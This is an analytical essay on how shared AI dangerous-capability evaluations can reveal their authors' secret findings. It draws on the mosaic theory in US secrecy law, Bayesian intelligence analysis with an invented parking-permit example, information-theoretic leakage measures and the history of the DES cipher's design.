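# How the design of shared AI evaluations can reveal dangerous-capability findings

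## The mosaic theory and dangerous-capability tests

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. AI developers and governments both run these tests. They have good reasons to share their methods, because outsiders can then check the results and don't have to build the same tests again. They also have reasons to keep results secret, because a criminal could use them to choose a model, or a rival state could use them to learn how far a programme has got.

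Even when a test's method is shared and its results are hidden, a careful reader can sometimes infer what the test's writers already knew, because that knowledge shaped what they wrote. US courts have argued over this general kind of inference for half a century under the name of the mosaic theory. The theory concerns the mosaic effect, in which pieces of information that reveal little individually reveal something sensitive when combined.

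### The parts of a test

A harmless, invented example shows what goes into an evaluation. A town sells residents parking permits, each with a ten-digit serial number. A secret rule determines the last two digits from the first eight, so that a warden's scanner can reject a made-up number. The council hires an evaluator to find out whether AI models help people forge permits.

The evaluator starts by choosing a domain, the field of harm that the test covers, which here is permit forgery. The evaluator then writes a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. In this one, a resident with a home printer and no training photographs permits on parked cars, works out the secret rule, and prints a permit with a number that the scanner will accept. The resident can take the photographs and print the permit without AI but might need it to work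 out the rule, so the tasks focus on that step. In each of forty puzzles, the model is given twenty valid serial numbers and must produce another. The score is the share of puzzles in which the scanner accepts the model's answer.

Setting the difficulty takes some trial and error. In the first draft, the rule behind each puzzle has a single arithmetic step, and every leading model solves nearly all the puzzles. This is called saturation: leading models score so high that the test no longer separates them. The evaluator switches to three-step rules. Setting tasks hard enough to tell strong models from weaker ones is called difficulty calibration. The evaluator also uses elicitation, the methods for drawing out a model's best performance. It lets the model write and run code, shows it worked examples and gives it ten attempts, because a low score without this effort is weak evidence about what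 a determined forger could get the model to do. A threshold ties the score to a consequence. If any model solves half the puzzles, the council will redesign its permits.

These choices make up the evaluation design. A finding is something the evaluator has learned about a model's dangerous capabilities or their actual misuse. For example, the council would have a finding if it learned that the best model solved 31 of the 40 puzzles, or that wardens caught eleven forged permits in March and the forgers had used a chatbot. The council could publish its whole design without stating either fact.

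A resident who reads the published design can still pick up clues about what the evaluator knows. The evaluator seems to consider the number rule an easier target than the paper or the hologram. The use of three-step puzzles suggests that some model already solves one-step puzzles. If last year's test covered parking meters, the switch to permits may make the resident wonder what the wardens found in the spring. These clues aren't proof, because the evaluator may have taken three-step rules from a textbook or made the test hard to leave room for next year's models. A clue is weaker the more often an evaluator with nothing to hide would have made the same choice.

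### From intelligence work to the courtroom

American judges considered this kind of reasoning in disputes about what the government must disclose. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court observed that an item that looks trivial to an outsider may matter a great deal to someone who knows the surrounding facts, and it doubted that judges could identify such items. Judge Robb (1978) quoted that passage in *Halkin v. Helms* and wrote that foreign intelligence work is "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger adventure.

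*Halkin* shows how specific the inference can be. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued officials of several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic communications. They alleged that the NSA had intercepted their international messages without warrants. The agency's computers searched the traffic against watchlists, which had at various times listed about 1,200 Americans. The plaintiffs wanted the NSA to say whether it had acquired their messages, and they argued that a yes or no would reveal nothing about its methods.

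Robb called the argument naive. A foreign organisation that had corresponded with several of the plaintiffs would know which circuits those messages had used. If it then learned whose messages the NSA had acquired and whose it had not, it could compare the two groups and work out which circuits the agency was monitoring. It could also infer from the names what American intelligence was worried about. The court let the government stay silent under the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. Working out the circuits depended as much on knowing whose messages had not been acquired as on knowing whose had. It also depended on the organisation's private knowledge, so a newspaper that had the same list but didn't know the circuits would have learned far less.

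The U.S. Supreme Court took up this reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a case under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public request records from federal agencies, subject to nine exemptions. The requesters wanted the names of the researchers and institutions behind MKULTRA, a Cold War programme in which the CIA paid for research on drugs and other means of controlling behaviour. The Court allowed the agency to withhold the researchers' names as "intelligence sources". It also allowed the agency to withhold the institutions' names, because someone who knew the project could often identify the researcher from the institution.

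In a part of the opinion more relevant to AI testing, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that an agency's questions can themselves be valuable to an adversary. Its example was a subscription to an obscure technical journal from Eastern Europe. Anybody could buy the journal, but revealing that the CIA read it could spoil its value. The choice to test a model on one subject out of hundreds can be revealing in much the same way. The CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, had given a further reason for secrecy in an affidavit, saying that the agency concealed its part in the research to avoid stimulating hostile countries' interest in the same areas.

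Justice Thurgood Marshall, with Justice William Brennan, agreed with the outcome but objected to nearly everything else. Marshall called the class of protected material "boundless", since almost any paper in the CIA's files, even a road map or telephone book, might help an observer discover where the agency gets its information. He also pointed out that the public already knew everything about MKULTRA except the researchers' names, so the worry about revealing topics of interest was irrelevant to the case. It is fair to ask of any mosaic claim whether the overall picture is already public, because one more detail then does little damage.

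After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government used the mosaic argument more often and applied it to missing information as well as to disclosed information. In *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*, a federal appeals court upheld the government's decision to close the deportation hearings of a whole class of detainees to the press and the public. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* recounts the judges' reasoning that evidence given at a hearing could help terrorists change their habits, and that missing evidence "could reveal what the investigation has not yet discovered." The counterpart in a published set of AI tests would be a subject that a reader expected to find but did not.

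### Secret compilations of open facts

Outside the courts, the same idea became a rule for officials who classify documents. Executive Order 13292, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it revealed "an additional association or relationship" that met the ordinary standard for secrecy and that the items did not reveal individually. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) replaced that order, and NASA's rule under the new order, *Compilation* (2013) in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the same two conditions.

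FOIA Update's *Significant New Decisions* gives an example from 1982, *Taylor v. Department of the Army*. A requester had asked for the results of evaluations in which the Army rated its major combat units. The Army replied that the ratings in aggregate could provide insight into overall military capability, and an appeals court accepted that the compilation could be secret even if its parts were not.

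The rule seems paradoxical. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a treatise chapter for the officials who apply such rules, opens by granting that it might seem obvious that nobody should classify a compilation of unclassified facts, given the burdens of secrecy. One way to resolve the paradox is to argue that the facts were never all harmless. If five items together reveal a secret, somebody should have classified one of them at the start. That works when an official can foresee the combination, but it works badly when the items come out over years, from different offices and sometimes from outsiders.

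The written rule requires more of an official than the courtroom argument usually does. To apply it properly, the official must identify the relationship that the compilation reveals and check that no single item already reveals it. An evaluator could do the same. Suppose the parking council publishes its puzzles in January, its threshold in March, and a short note in May on why the puzzles became harder. A reviewer who reads only the May note will see nothing wrong with it. Reviewers can spot the aggregation hazard (the risk that releasing one more harmless-looking item completes a sensitive picture) only if they keep a list of everything already published and check the note against it.

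### Objections to the theory

David Pozen, then a student at Yale Law School, published the first detailed study of the theory in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. In the abstract, which appears in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, Pozen concedes that the theory is "essentially valid". But Pozen objected that agencies had applied it in ways that were unfalsifiable and open to abuse and overbreadth, and wanted judges to look harder at agencies' claims based on the theory.

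Pozen explained the difficulty in WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, a radio interview from the same year. The government asserts that some adversary might use a piece of information, perhaps in an unknown way, and a requester cannot show that no such adversary exists. The argument also has no natural limit, because almost any fact becomes more dangerous when combined with others, so it will appeal to an agency with a weak case for secrecy. Pozen added that people draw inferences across pieces of information all the time, so every secrecy case is essentially a mosaic case, and the government should get no special treatment for using the metaphor.

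According to Pozen, the government had lost only one FOIA case in which it used the argument at the time of the interview. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter asked for summary statistics on the FBI's use of search warrants that allow agents to delay telling the target. The government answered that adversaries could study the pattern of use and adjust. The court did its own analysis, found the argument too weak, and ordered release. The result makes sense when compared with *Halkin*, where Robb could identify the reader, what that reader already knew, and what the reader would conclude. It is much harder to say what a suspect would do differently after learning a summary figure. A claim that spells out the steps from reader to conclusion can turn out to be false, which largely answers the objection that it can't be tested.

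*The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) distinguishes the fact that insignificant pieces of information may become significant in combination from the arguments based on it. The fact is uncontroversial, but using it to justify withholding records, silencing a speaker or collecting data is not. Such an argument also requires that a real adversary holds the other pieces and would combine them correctly, and that the harm would outweigh what the public loses. The same fact can be used against the government. Just Security describes how opponents of the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records argued that a mass of trivial records exposes a person's whole life.

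The government usually replies that judges cannot see the whole picture. In *Sims* the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the CIA's director must be familiar with it "as judges are not", and said the director's decisions therefore deserved great deference. It added that merely explaining why something must stay secret could give a foreign agency valuable information. The argument has some merit, because an official may know from secret reports that an adversary already holds nine pieces out of ten and be unable to say so in open court. But a judge can read a secret affidavit in private, as the judge in *Halkin* did, so the argument is a better reason for explaining in private than for not explaining at all. Pozen argued in the WNYC Studios interview that courts should defer to the experts without abandoning review.

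Researchers could, in principle, settle part of this by giving analysts a set of released documents and seeing what they can reconstruct. The FBI tried something similar. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019), FBI director William Webster published an article in 1982 about a test called Operation Mosaic. Webster reviewed how a requester could combine released records with later releases or personal knowledge to expose sensitive sources or investigations. The researcher Ryan Shapiro later requested the files on that operation. The FBI found three counterintelligence and organised-crime files containing the phrase, but told Shapiro that they fell outside his request. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the FBI's explanation was not detailed enough and sent the case back.

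An earlier ruling in Shapiro's litigation concerned the FBI's "search slips", internal records of how it had looked for documents. Lawfare reported in 2017 that a judge allowed the bureau to withhold them case by case where they would help a skilled requester assemble a mosaic. A slip contains little of what is in the files, but it can show where the bureau looked, which may be enough to help such a requester.

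### How closely judges check

If courts tested secrecy claims carefully, their rulings would show which mosaic arguments are credible. In *Defense and Deference*, Perlin (2020) set out to measure how carefully courts test claims under FOIA's Exemption 1, which covers properly classified national-security information. Agencies defend these withholdings with written declarations, and courts decide largely based on them. Perlin reasoned that if a declaration's quality doesn't affect the result, judges probably aren't examining it.

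Perlin collected decisions issued after Executive Order 13526 of December 2009, including every case found outside the District of Columbia's federal courts and a random sample of cases from those courts. Perlin scored each government declaration from 0 to 3 without looking at the outcome, choosing the higher score when in doubt. Boilerplate, such as a bare statement that the documents contained "intelligence sources and methods", scored 0, while a declaration that named a concrete harm and explained how disclosure would cause it scored 3. Ten Yale students also scored a random set, and their averages matched Perlin's. The statistical model also controlled for the classification level of the records, whether the judge had inspected them privately, whether the government had filed a secret declaration, and which party's presidents had appointed the judges.

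| Quality of declaration | Decisions | Withholding upheld | Withholding struck down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly inadequate) | 21 | 76.2% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 26 | 69.2% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 18 | 83.3% | 0.0% |
| 3 (clearly adequate) | 41 | 85.4% | 4.9% |

In the remaining decisions, courts asked for more information or otherwise postponed a ruling. Judges struck down a withholding outright in 5 of 106 decisions. Perlin found no statistically significant effect of quality on the outcome and concluded that courts largely rubber-stamp the government's claims.

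The firmest result is in the top row, which shows that the government won sixteen of the twenty-one cases in which its declaration failed even the lenient standard courts profess to apply. The claim that quality does not matter is less certain. The government's win rate differs by about nine percentage points between the worst and best declarations, but with so few cases the margin of error is roughly twenty points either way, so the data fit a sizeable effect as well as none. The study also covers all Exemption 1 claims, not only mosaic arguments, though Perlin names the mosaic theory as one of the things that entrench deference.

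An older case in the article shows that an unexamined declaration can cover material that has already been published. The *Washington Post* sued the Defense Department for about 14,000 pages of records on the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980. Seven years into the suit, a court-appointed expert reviewed a sample, and the department then agreed to reassess some of it. The papers it released included the text of an Associated Press news report. A judge who does not examine the records cannot tell whether a mosaic claim is right, so the government's long record of wins is poor evidence either way. Judges may face the mosaic argument again in the 2026 lawsuit over the US framework for testing AI models.

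### Leaking content and leaking a finding

Writing outside the legal literature, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The paper catalogues these hazards but doesn't estimate how common the harms are or compare them with the benefits of openness, so it doesn't prove that a given document should stay secret.

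Several of the hazards Bostrom lists bear on shared tests. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent idea, even one already in print. Bostrom explains that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary has to search for the ones that work, and a defender who worries publicly about one of them shortens the search. Turner's reason for hiding the CIA's link to MKULTRA was of this sort. Bostrom also lists a signalling hazard, in which an action indirectly reveals some hidden quality of the person who takes it. His examples concern reputation, such as academics who avoid a subject because cranks like it, but the category extends fairly easily to an evaluator whose choice of test reveals what the evaluator knows.

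A shared test can therefore leak in two ways. It leaks content when its material is hazardous in itself. In the parking example, that would be a puzzle built on the town's real serial-number rule. In biology, it might be an answer key that supplies a missing laboratory step. An expert can usually spot such an item by reading it. The evaluator can then remove it or replace it with a proxy task, which is a safer task that requires similar skills.

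A test leaks a finding when its existence, subject or difficulty lets a reader infer what the evaluator has learned. Even if every puzzle in the parking test used a made-up rule that was useless to forgers, the set as a whole would still suggest that the council had come to worry about serial numbers. Deleting hazardous lines does not prevent this inference. Conspicuous deletion may make the leak worse because, as Bostrom notes, an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. An expert who reads the test item by item will not catch the leak, because judging it requires knowing why the evaluator chose these tasks, what the evaluator would have chosen without the finding, and what the likely reader already knows.

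## How a reader works back from a test to its author's findings

A reader who wants to know what prompted a published test has to compare how likely the evaluator would have been to write it after finding something dangerous with how likely the evaluator would have been to write it without such a finding. Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for updating a belief on new evidence, turns that comparison into an estimate of how likely it is that a dangerous finding preceded the test.

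Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's experiments with the theorem, wrote it as R = P × L in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. P is the odds in favour of a hypothesis before the evidence arrives, and R is the odds afterwards. L, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If foreign troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is imminent as when it is not, L is 2, and news of the move doubles the odds of war. Evidence that is equally likely either way has an L of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however alarming it looks.

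### What a reader can observe

Suppose a chatbot's developer, rather than the town council, publishes a permit-forging test. The reader wants to know whether the developer has seen one of its models work out a real town's rule for numbering permits.

The domain is the easiest design choice to see. Hardly any large developer would think to test a subject as obscure as parking permits, so such a test is a stronger clue to its author's findings than one for help with cyberattacks, which nearly all of them test for.

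Detail in the threat model can also be a clue, since a developer that has watched somebody forge a permit can describe the steps more closely than one that has only imagined it. Sometimes the details include numbers a reader can use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's threshold for a model that improves itself. One way to meet it is to deliver a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for example "sped up to just 4 weeks". A reader can multiply four weeks by five to get OpenAI's rough figure for how long such a step took, which is twenty weeks. This leak is minor, because outsiders could already make a guess from the dates OpenAI announced the two models.

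A test's difficulty hints at what current models can already do, and in cybersecurity and biology a reader can calculate this more exactly. Omissions are harder to use because the reader must first know what to expect. Richards Heuer, in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981), describes an experiment in which people saw a diagram of everything that could go wrong with a system. Some saw a version with branches missing, and even experts in the field mostly failed to notice the gaps. Heuer advised analysts to work out what they would expect to observe if a hypothesis were true, and then to ask whether its absence means anything. If the developer tested permit forgery last year and drops it this year, every model may now pass the test easily, or the developer may have continued the work in secret. Which is more likely depends partly on what disclosure rules allow.

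Revisions show which parts of a design changed. Frontier safety policies are the documents in which AI developers explain how they will handle severe risks. They commonly include a promise of periodic updates, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR (2025) also hosts a marked comparison of one developer's November 2025 changes to its framework. A sudden change between scheduled updates is stronger evidence of a finding than a scheduled change, which is only weak evidence.

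The same reasoning applies to timing. Developers commonly test models before and after release, so a new suite at a product launch is routine. The reader also needs to allow for the delay between a test's design and its publication. Zlotnick warned that evidence about a government's current policy loses value as the policy changes. Similarly, a test that its authors designed in January can reflect only what they knew then, even if they publish it in December.

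### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The reader starts with a 20% estimate (odds of 1 to 4) that the developer has seen the capability, then makes three observations.

| Observation | Chance if the developer has seen the capability | Chance if it has not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate from this clue alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer builds a permit-forging suite | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.67 | 40% |
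| The suite uses hard, three-step puzzles | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 43% |
| The threat model describes the forger's steps closely | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 33% |

The chances for the puzzles and the threat model apply to developers that have already built a suite. For the suite itself, multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by 2.67 gives odds of 2 to 3, or a probability of 40%. The other estimates in the last column come from the same calculation, leaving out the remaining clues.

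None of the three clues alone makes it more likely than not that the developer has seen the capability. But their likelihood ratios multiply to 16, which raises the odds from 1:4 (20%) to 4:1 (80%). A reviewer who checked each clue separately, and objected only to those that pushed the estimate past 50%, would approve all three.

The multiplication is valid only if the clues are conditionally independent. Among developers that have seen the capability, hard puzzles must be equally common in suites with and without close threat models, and the same must hold among developers that have not seen it.

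The starting estimate also matters a lot. With the same three clues, a reader who starts at 5% ends at 46%, and one who starts at 50% ends at 94%. The CIA met this problem in 1967 when it replayed the Cuban missile crisis, as Zlotnick recounted in an earlier article, *A Theorem for Prediction*. The analysts set the odds for January 1962 at ten to one against the Soviet Union shipping strategic missiles to Cuba, then weighed the evidence in the order it had arrived. The odds against fell to three to one by mid-September and were even by the end of the first week of October. The estimate moved in the right direction, but this was a single case, and the people choosing the ratios knew how the crisis had ended. Zlotnick also noted that the many reports covered few separate subjects, so the starting odds strongly influenced the result. A reader of AI tests will usually have even fewer clues.

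Most people would give an estimate well below 80%. In experiments at the University of Michigan that Zlotnick described, participants judged how strongly each event in a scenario pointed to war. When their own judgements implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, they typically gave odds of about 2 to 1. An intelligence service that calculates the odds from its judgements avoids this underestimate.

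### When clues overlap

Suppose every developer buys its permit suite from the same contractor, whose standard package includes three-step puzzles and a close description of the forger's steps. Any developer that orders the suite then gets the puzzles and the description too, whatever it has seen. The puzzles and the description therefore each have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the reader's estimate stays at the 40% reached on seeing the suite. A reader who doesn't know about the contractor will multiply all three ratios, in effect counting one decision three times, and arrive at 80%.

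The CIA's analysts had a rule to merge items of evidence so closely linked that judging them separately would amount to double counting. For example, they counted successive photographs of builders at work on one anti-aircraft missile site as a single piece of evidence about whether the site was operational.

If the developer would build the suite regardless of what it had seen, the suite's own ratio is 1 as well. With the contractor's standard package, the test reveals nothing about the developer's findings and the estimate stays at 20%. A developer that always tests for permit forgery reveals nothing by choosing that subject, but it may still set the difficulty and write the threat model in light of what it has seen. If it does, the ratios for those two choices multiply to 6, and the estimate rises to 60%.

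### Innocent explanations

The hypothesis that the developer has not seen the capability covers many different situations. Zlotnick called such a hypothesis a catch-all and showed how it can make evidence less useful. Suppose an analyst has already concluded that a large country is at least putting heavy pressure on a small neighbour. Troops on the border are then weak evidence of a planned invasion, because the large country would be almost as likely to move them there if it were bluffing, and the likelihood ratio is about 1. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a CIA guide to weighing evidence, tells analysts to begin by listing every possible explanation, ideally in a group, because people are poor at thinking of them all.

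The list of possible reasons for an AI test should include regulation. According to the Georgetown research centre CSET, the European Union's code of practice for AI providers requires them to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. The August 2025 version of the developer's framework that METR hosts uses the same four as its primary categories. A reader can learn almost nothing from those categories about what the developer has found.

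A rule also changes what a reader can infer about developers it doesn't cover. In the permit suite example, suppose that 80 of 100 developers that have seen the capability build a suite, as do 30 of 100 that have not, and that a law forces ten in each group to build theirs. A suite from one of those ten leaves the estimate at 20%. Among the rest, 70 of the 90 that have seen the capability build a suite, compared with 20 of the 90 that have not. For a suite from one of these developers, the likelihood ratio rises from 2.67 to 3.5 and the estimate from 40% to 47%, because the reader can rule out legal duty as the reason for building it.

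Evaluators also borrow from one another, so they may choose a design simply because it is common. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, takes the vocabulary of its threat model from existing public frameworks. Borrowing makes similar designs weak evidence of what an evaluator found. It also makes departures more noticeable, but these can have ordinary explanations too. METR observes that the policies of the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI developer Cohere concentrate on risks in particular domains instead of focusing only on catastrophe. The companies' lines of business may explain this.

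Staff expertise and public news influence which tests developers write. A team that includes a former traffic warden may produce a convincing permit-forging test without having seen a model forge anything. A newspaper story about fake permits can prompt several developers to build the same suite in the same month.

Precaution is probably the most common reason for a hard test. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that developers cannot run evaluations constantly, so they build in a safety buffer. They choose a passing score that a model should reach while still some months, or some amount of computing power, short of the dangerous threshold. The paper also favors tests that measure gradual improvement over pass-or-fail tests. A developer that follows this advice may well include puzzles that no current model can solve.

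Sometimes an evaluator publishes a test to influence others. Zlotnick's example was President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. Kennedy presumably hoped the warnings would make the shipments less likely. An analyst who mechanically raised the odds of missiles, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to issue warnings if they were coming, would overlook this purpose. Similarly, a government that publishes a permit-forging test may want developers to look for a danger it has not found itself.

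Heuer wrote that people overestimate how far other governments follow a coherent plan, and overlook accidents, blunders, bargaining between offices and standard procedures. An AI developer's test suite can also result from any of these, and readers tend to give such explanations too little weight.

### Decoys

A developer that expects readers to draw these inferences can try to mislead them, for example by publishing a test on a subject where it has found nothing. Suppose that half of the developers that have not seen the capability, and would not otherwise have built a permit suite, publish one as a decoy. The chance that a developer without the finding publishes a suite rises from 0.3 to 0.65. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.23, so seeing a suite raises a reader's estimate that the developer has the finding only from 20% to 24%. The decoys also make honest tests less revealing when they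 come from developers that have seen the capability.

The US Army planned something comparable for a missile interceptor in the 1980s. According to *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the plan was to make near misses look like hits to influence Soviet perceptions of American defences. The plan was in place for the first two of four tests but did not affect their outcomes, and the Defense Department dropped it before the third. GAO found that the fourth test, in 1984, was a real collision. But the department never told Congress about the plan, and members later worried that misleading claims about the test had helped justify a $30 billion investment in missile defence. An AI developer that puts decoys in a shared suite would run the same risk of misleading its own regulators and partners, who read the same documents as its rivals.

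Deception works best when it confirms what the target already believes. Heuer cited Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases in which somebody attempted it, and 79% of the cases exploited the target's preconceptions. The success rate may be too high because, as Heuer noted, historians pay more attention to deception than to its absence. Still, a decoy test for biological weapons would probably fool more readers than one on a harmless subject, because readers already expect developers to worry about biology.

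A reader on the lookout for decoys could also throw away a true clue. Whaley found ten cases in which detailed plans for an attack reached the enemy beforehand. The enemy believed all five sets of fake plans and dismissed four of the five genuine sets as fakes. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that this kind of mistake can happen.

Zlotnick advised that analysts of propaganda need not decide whether a statement is true, so long as they base their analysis on why somebody made it. A reader can treat a published test the same way and ask how likely the developer would be to release it, sincerely or not, under each hypothesis.

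### Items that reveal nothing alone

According to the abstract of Pozen's study, as quoted by Free Government Information, combined items have "analytic synergies". In the permit example, each clue moved the estimate a little until it reached 80%. With true synergy, by contrast, a reader learns nothing about the secret from any item alone.

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 80% as many permit puzzles as a human panel, without giving the panel's score. If the panel solved 10 of the 40 puzzles, the model solved 8, and if the panel solved all 40, the model solved 32. The reader can't tell whether the model reached the threshold of half the puzzles. A psychologist then publishes a paper on how people spot number patterns, which reports that the panel solved 35 of the 40 and doesn't mention AI. A reader who finds both documents can work out that the model solved 28 puzzles and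 passed the threshold.

The developer's figure gives a little information by itself, since it rules out a perfect score. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, give a case where neither piece of information helps alone. It amounts to tossing two fair coins when the secret is whether they match. One bit is the amount of information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. Either coin alone provides zero bits about the secret, while the two together provide one bit, which is the whole answer.

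Griffith and Koch distinguish synergy from redundancy, in which two items carry the same information, as the contractor's puzzles and threat model did. They show that a reviewer can miss synergy by comparing what the whole collection reveals with the sum of what each item reveals. If two items share one bit and yield another only in combination, the collection reveals two bits. The sum is also two, because it counts the shared bit twice, so the comparison shows no synergy. Griffith and Koch therefore compare the whole with the union of its parts, which counts shared information once.

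A reviewer cannot tell from a release alone whether combining it with outside information would reveal more than the two reveal separately. In an example from Dwork and Naor's *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010), a database gives the average height of women of each nationality, and an adversary knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals relatively little alone, but combined with the database it gives her exact height. Dwork and Naor proved that, under fairly general conditions, for any useful release there is some outside fact that is harmless alone but would cause a breach when combined with the release.

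They conceded that the adversary in their proof is "arguably contrived", so the theorem does not show that a real reader is likely to know the missing fact. But an outside evaluator with access to a company's internal tests knows many more of the missing facts than a member of the public does. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that the companies most concerned about security could give such evaluators only high-level information about internal testing.

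### When a design leaks nothing

A design leaks nothing about the findings only if it is statistically independent of them. That is, the chance of each possible design must be the same whatever the evaluator has found. Every likelihood ratio is then 1. If D is the design and F is the finding, the condition is that their mutual information is zero:

I(D; F) = Σ P(d, f) log₂ [P(d, f) / (P(d) P(f))] = 0

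The sum runs over every combination of a design d and a finding f. Mutual information is the average amount, in bits, by which learning the design reduces a reader's uncertainty about the finding. In the permit example, the reader starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty, and learning whether the developer built a suite removes 0.12 bits on average. That average includes the case where the developer builds no suite, which lowers the reader's estimate from 20% to about 7%.

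The condition is similar to non-interference in computer security. A program satisfies non-interference if changing its secret input never changes its public output. Researchers in quantitative information flow measure how much information about a secret leaks through observable outputs (*Statistic Maximal Leakage*, 2024). *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) credits Millen with connecting non-interference to zero mutual information in 1987. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) shows that zero leakage on any one of five measures is equivalent to non-interference, provided that every combination of inputs is possible.

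The measures can give different results once there is some leakage. Mutual information is an average, so it can be tiny even when one rare design would completely reveal the finding. An evaluator with a single finding to protect should also look at the most revealing design it might publish.

Independence must also hold given what the reader already knows. *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) defines conditional mutual information, which measures how much two quantities depend on each other once a third is known. If K is the reader's other knowledge, the requirement becomes I(D; F | K) = 0. In the synergy example, the panel's score was independent of the model's ability, so it met the simpler requirement, but it failed this one for any reader who knew the 80% figure.

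Making a test's design fully independent of the evaluator's findings would make its difficulty hard to calibrate, because calibration depends on knowing how models perform. Without that knowledge, an evaluator could easily write puzzles that every model solves or that none can. *Formal approaches to information hiding* points out that some leakage is tolerable or even intended, as in an election, where the published totals reveal something about how people voted. An evaluator could likewise accept some leakage by fixing its list of domains in advance but continuing to calibrate the difficulty. The hard puzzles would then still raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 43%, even if the threat model came from a standard template.

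## Two cryptographic standards that embodied secret knowledge

Nobody can check the estimates in the permit example, because the developer is invented. Checking such estimates requires a real case in which designers kept something they knew secret and it later came out. Cryptography offers two such cases, both involving published standards for protecting data that the NSA had a part in. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 for sensitive but unclassified data such as bank transfers. The government issued the Secure Hash Standard in 1993 and revised it in 1995.

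### The tables inside DES

IBM designed DES and submitted it to the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The bureau published the technical specifications on 17 March 1975, according to NIST's short history, *Data Encryption Standard*. Anyone could read every step of the cipher, but IBM did not explain why it had chosen certain tables.

DES scrambles a 64-bit block of data in sixteen rounds, using a secret 56-bit key. Each round combines half the block with some bits of the key and looks up the result in eight tables, called substitution boxes, or S-boxes. Each table replaces six bits with four. Everything else in the cipher only moves bits around or combines them by XOR, an operation that gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Without the tables, an attacker could write the whole encryption as a set of simple equations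 and solve them for the key.

By 1974, IBM's designers knew of a powerful attack that exploits patterns in such tables. They called it the T attack, and it is now known as differential cryptanalysis. One of the designers, Coppersmith (1994), described it in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*.

The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in bits of the attacker's choosing. The machine XORs the same key bits into both, which doesn't change the difference between them, so the attacker can follow that difference into a table without knowing the key. Some input differences lead to a particular output difference unusually often. In one example, 32 pairs of inputs have the difference 110100, and eight of them produce the output difference 0010, where an even spread would give two. The attacker combines likely steps like this across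 the rounds to predict an output difference, then has a huge number of pairs encrypted. The pairs whose outputs differ in the predicted way reveal bits of the key.

IBM chose the tables, and the wiring between them, to make every such string of steps improbable. One rule required two inputs that differed in a single bit to give outputs that differed in at least two, so that small differences would spread. Another capped the chance of any step through a table at one in four. The designers also saw that the attacker's most promising route ran through three neighbouring tables in every other round, and they wrote a rule specifically for it. In the finished cipher, that route's chance of success is about 1 in 234 for every two rounds.

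Coppersmith explains that IBM withheld these rules after discussions with the NSA because readers could have used them to work out the attack, which works against many ciphers, and this would have weakened the United States' advantage over other countries. IBM and the NSA still published the tables that the rules had produced.

### What outsiders noticed

Outsiders soon saw that the tables were not random. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records a meeting the bureau held in September 1976, at which Neil Sloane of Bell Labs remarked that the tables looked constructed. IBM's Walter Tuchman agreed and said that the company had selected them to make the cipher stronger. He added that when IBM sought approval to export the cipher, it discovered that it had "inadvertently utilized classified design principles", and the NSA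 asked it to keep them quiet. The NSA had also asked IBM not to release details of any attack it had tried.

John Scantlin of Lexar, a company that had analysed the cipher, feared the tables could hide a trap door, a deliberate weakness known only to its makers. Martin Hellman of Stanford thought the NSA had an interest in a weak standard. Robert Morris of Bell Labs answered that well-designed tables should be better than random ones, though the secrecy shocked him too. Most participants accepted IBM's explanation.

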